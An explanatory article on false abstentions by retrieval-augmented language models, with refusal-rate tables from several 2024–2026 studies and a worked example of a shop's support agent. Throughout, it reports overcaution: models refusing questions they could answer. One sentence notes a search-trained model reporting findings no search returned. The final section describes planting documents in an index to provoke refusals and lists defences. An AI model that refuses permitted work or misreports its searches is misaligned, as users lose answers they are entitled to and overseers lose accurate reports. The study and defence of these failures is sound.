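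In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad passages make models refuse questions they can answer. They asked each model every question many times without passages, counted the ones it usually got right as known, and then asked again with passages. In their example, a model that knows when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended reads about a bobsleigh event at the same Games and replies that it doesn't know.

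Without passages, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions within its knowledge. With ten irrelevant passages it refused 35.5% of them, and with one useful passage among the ten it again refused none. The irrelevant passages also raised wrong answers to these questions from 21.7% to 50.0%, so correct answers fell from 78% to about 15%. Simply pushing this model to answer more often would probably turn many of its refusals into mistakes.

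Training a model to admit uncertainty can add to the problem. R-Tuning teaches a model to flag the questions it gets wrong, using examples without passages. Zhou and colleagues compared it with training on examples that include passages. The first three columns of figures show how often Qwen2.5-7B refused known questions. The last column counts correct answers and correct abstentions across all questions.

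| Training | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One useful, nine irrelevant | Right replies with ten irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 0% | 29.0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% | 45.7% |
| Examples with irrelevant passages | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| The same, plus examples with useful passages | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 46.0% |

R-Tuning nearly doubled false abstentions when every passage was irrelevant. It still raised the share of right replies, because the model also refused more questions that it couldn't answer. Training with irrelevant passages gave the best result when the search failed, but the model refused 17.1% of known questions even when it had a useful passage. A developer therefore needs to know how often the search fails before choosing between the two training methods.

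Zhou and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no further training. The system measures how uncertain the model is without passages and how much the passages change that uncertainty. It then decides whether the model's memory or the passages can support an answer, and considers abstaining only if neither can. Compared with an ordinary uncertainty threshold, this cut false abstentions from 46.2% to 17.6% for the model trained on irrelevant passages, and raised correct replies from 67.3% to 72.9%. The test used only irrelevant passages, and the method requires sampling many answers with and without passages.

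### Strict instructions and strict checkers

*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 100 questions about Korean regional policy reports, 90 of which could be answered from the reports. A plain RAG system was instructed to use only the retrieved text and to return a fixed refusal if the answer wasn't there. In each of three runs it refused all ten unanswerable questions, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones.

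In about half of those false refusals, the search had returned at least one passage that the benchmark marks as evidence. Khoeurn and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strict instruction. That may slightly overstate the model's error, because the search had returned all the marked evidence in only one case per run. In many of the other cases, a partial answer might have been the best possible reply.

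Their own system, which uses five language model agents, never gave a clean refusal to an answerable question. They then added a guard that replaces the draft answer with a refusal if a checker finds that the passages support fewer than half of the draft's claims. The guarded system refused 7 to 11 answerable questions per run and 5 to 7 of the ten unanswerable ones. With the guard, average correctness on answerable questions fell from 1.46 to 1.37 out of 2.

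### Answers spread over several passages

A model may also refuse when it has all the evidence but fails to put it together. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, March 2026) has 54 answerable questions, written in Japanese about invented companies, people and products so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each came with at least eight passages in random order, including the ones needed for the answer. The benchmark also has 60 cases that called for abstention, mostly made by removing the useful passages. GPT-5 translated everything into English. The table shows some of the 15 models tested.

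| Model | False abstentions, Japanese / English | Correct on abstention cases, Japanese / English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% / 37.0% | 95.0% / 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% / 22.2% | 60.0% / 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7% / 7.4% | 73.3% / 85.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% / 9.3% | 90.0% / 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% / 9.3% | 80.0% / 88.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7% / 1.9% | 78.3% / 86.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining when it should, but it also answered the fewest of the questions it could have answered. GPT-5 did nearly as well on the abstention cases with about a quarter as many false abstentions, so a cautious model doesn't have to leave that many answerable questions unanswered. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both, probably because it often failed to identify whether the passages answered the question. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. Each answerable question changes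 a model's score by almost two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

Long tables caused particular trouble. When a table was too long for one passage, Itai and colleagues split it and repeated the header in each part. Nearly all the models still failed to find the relevant figures when the parts were out of order, and they often abstained. If the shop keeps its return periods in one long table, it should store the table whole or put the parts back in order before the model reads them, because lowering the threshold wouldn't help the model find the right figures.

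### Should the agent answer from memory?

Sometimes the retrieved passages lack the answer but the model can answer correctly without them, as Claude Opus 5.5 often could in Chandradevan and colleagues' Wikipedia test. Researchers disagree about whether the model should answer or abstain in these cases.

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removes the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of its datasets and treats refusal as the desired behaviour. It counts a correct answer to one of these questions as a "gold leak" rather than a success. The argument for this strict standard is that the operator promised sourced answers, and without a source, a reader can't check an answer and the operator can't correct it by editing a document. The model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its memory is right, as Setiawan's cross-checks showed by withholding many good answers.

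Some papers treat abstaining as harmful when it withholds an answer that would have helped. *ERA* (2026) counts a question as answerable if either the model's memory or the retrieved documents hold the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) similarly treats the whole system as having one knowledge boundary and expects an answer to any question inside it. *Trust or Abstain?* counts abstaining as correct only when both sources are wrong. Joren and colleagues call it "heavy-handed" to abstain solely because the retrieved context is insufficient, since the 2024 models they tested answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly.

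That range overstates how much the models knew. It includes lucky guesses, some of them about what an ambiguous question meant, and mistakes by the automatic rater.

Even taken at face value, the figures don't make a strong case for always answering. If a model gets 62% of these questions right and the rest wrong, answering is better than abstaining only if an error does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At 35% accuracy, the limit drops to about 0.54 times. A model that abstains on some of the questions it doesn't know would do better, but the operator still has to consider what people use the answers for.

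| Request | Better default without a source | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund period | Abstain | The shop sets it and can change it |
| A dose from a hospital's protocol | Abstain | An error could injure a patient, and staff need the protocol itself |
| Authority to cite in a court filing | Abstain, or suggest leads to check | The lawyer has to cite a real source |
| How to pair Bluetooth headphones | Answer with a label | The advice is general, and the customer can try it safely |
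| Background on a familiar scientific idea | Answer with a label | The facts are stable and easy to look up |
| A value for another program to store | Abstain with a status code | The program may ignore a written warning |

### Answering with a label

A labelled answer, which tells the user what the agent hasn't verified, is a compromise between abstaining and answering normally. For the pairing question, the agent could reply: "I found no page about this in our help centre. Most Bluetooth headphones enter pairing mode when you hold the power button, but I haven't checked this for your model."

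In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research products, ChatGPT sometimes replied that it couldn't find a particular judgment or law, then answered from its own knowledge. Lawyers and law librarians, who didn't know which product wrote each reply, gave some of these answers partial credit. Such answers can therefore be useful, but the grades don't show whether a hurried reader would notice the warning.

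The label has to be accurate, so ordinary code should add it rather than the model. Search-R1, the search-trained model, reported findings that no search had returned. The code could add the label whenever the sufficiency check fails or the draft cites no supporting passage. It should also remove citations to irrelevant pages, since a link to the warranty page would make it look as though the shop had confirmed the pairing advice.

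Adding a warning also doesn't make it acceptable to answer a different question. On unanswerable questions, the five-agent system of Khoeurn and colleagues mostly acknowledged the gap and then gave related information anyway. Someone who asks for a 2023 figure and gets the 2021 one may copy it into a report without the caveat. Khoeurn and colleagues therefore count such hedges separately from refusals and answers, which seems sensible for any test of labelled replies.

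### A legal research tool that often didn't answer

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) studied three commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. Between March and May 2024, they asked the tools 202 questions and graded the replies by hand. They called a reply incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point of the question, or gave a correct answer without citing a source. They counted false statements and citations to sources that didn't support the claim as hallucinations.

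| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Just over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | About 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Just over 1 in 6 |

Magesh and colleagues attribute the 62% to the documents that Ask Practical Law AI could search. It drew only on articles by lawyers at its owner, Thomson Reuters, while the other two tools also searched cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters objected in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had used the tool for primary-law research, which it wasn't built for. That is a fair point about the product, but the company also marketed the underlying collection for general legal research. Lawyers who asked the tool about case law would have run into the same gaps.

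Ask Practical Law AI's frequent refusals didn't make its remaining answers reliable. Excluding incomplete replies, close to half of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. A high refusal rate can look like caution when the tool lacks the right documents and is no better at detecting its own errors.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading these results with caution because the flaws appear to belong to earlier versions of the products. Vals AI collected newer results in July 2025 by giving 200 legal research questions to four products. Alexi reported that it couldn't find suitable documents for 2 questions, and Midpage and ChatGPT did so for 8 each. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack also gave no response to 4 questions and Midpage to 3. When the products answered, their accuracy was 78 to 81%.

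Those refusal rates of 1 to 4% are much lower than the earlier ones, but the comparison is weak because the questions and grading were different. The earlier study could grade a correct answer as incomplete if it lacked a citation. Vals AI also let companies withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing. The new results therefore don't show whether the three tools from 2024 have improved.

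### What a refusal costs

General-purpose products also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three that were almost equally accurate when they did answer. The last two columns are calculated for 1,000 questions.

| Product | Declined | Accuracy when answering | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 867 | 22 |
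| OpenAI | 3.3% | 98.0% | 948 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.2% | 97.0% | 968 | 30 |

Compared with Gemini, CustomGPT.ai gave 101 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if an error does about 13 times as much harm as a right answer does good. OpenAI's product gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than CustomGPT.ai. The paper appears to have been written by people with ties to CustomGPT.ai, so its choice of questions and scoring warrants some caution, although this comparison is unfavorable to the company.

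Someone has to handle the questions an agent declines. Suppose the shop gets 5,000 questions a day, of which 4,500 are answerable, and its trigger wrongly fires on 5% of those. Staff receive 225 questions a day that the agent might have answered. If each costs $5 and takes ten minutes to handle, these questions cost the shop $1,125 a day and fill the working day of nearly five people, so customers with harder problems wait longer.

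Other users won't wait for staff and will look elsewhere. A lawyer who got no answer from Ask Practical Law AI in 2024 could have turned to GPT-4, which hallucinated more than any of the three legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested. By the time of the Vals AI study, ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products, though its sources scored lower. A shop's customer is worse off than the lawyer, because an outside chatbot or forum may have only an old refund period or another shop's. When the agent abstains, it should at least link to the official policy page or offer a way to reach staff.

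Refusals may also affect some groups of users more than others. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 8 of the 54 answerable questions from Itai and colleagues when they were asked in Japanese, and on 20 when they were asked in English. Gemma 3 27B wrongly abstained on 9 in Japanese and 4 in English. An average across languages would hide these differences, which may be partly due to the translation. A trigger that counts the words a question shares with the help pages could also cause more false abstentions for customers who write in dialect, misspell words or use a different language from the pages. The shop should measure false abstentions separately for each language it serves, and set separate thresholds if the rates differ much.

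Software can misread a refusal. Suppose a stock program asks the support agent for each product's refund period and saves the first number in the reply. If the agent answers that it can't find a period for the X200 headphones, the program records 200 days. Language models can misjudge refusals too. In the study by Khoeurn and colleagues, a language model judge agreed with human reviewers about whether a reply was a refusal in only 45 of 80 cases, while a simple rule based on stock phrases and length agreed in 67.

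When the agent abstains, it should send the receiving program a status such as "abstained" in a separate field, with a reason and an empty value. The program has to check that field before it stores anything. The agent should also distinguish "not found" from "does not exist", or a failed search for a refund policy could become a record that the shop gives no refunds.

### When someone wants the agent to refuse

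Anyone who can add documents to the index may be able to make an agent refuse questions that it would otherwise answer. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that the content of retrieved passages can lead a model to refuse a harmless question. A system that fails closed is especially exposed to this kind of disruption, because every provoked refusal blocks an answer or adds to the staff's queue. Failing open instead would let more false answers through, so it is better to limit how much damage one document can do:

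- Restrict who can publish to the index, and keep customers' comments out of searches about the shop's own rules.
- Before refusing, remove any suspect passage and check whether the remaining ones are enough.
- Log the passages behind each refusal. If one new document keeps appearing, withdraw it until a person has reviewed it.
- Keep earlier snapshots of the index, so that staff can quickly restore one.
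- Use ordinary code to answer the most common questions from a trusted database, so that customers can still get the refund period while staff repair the index.
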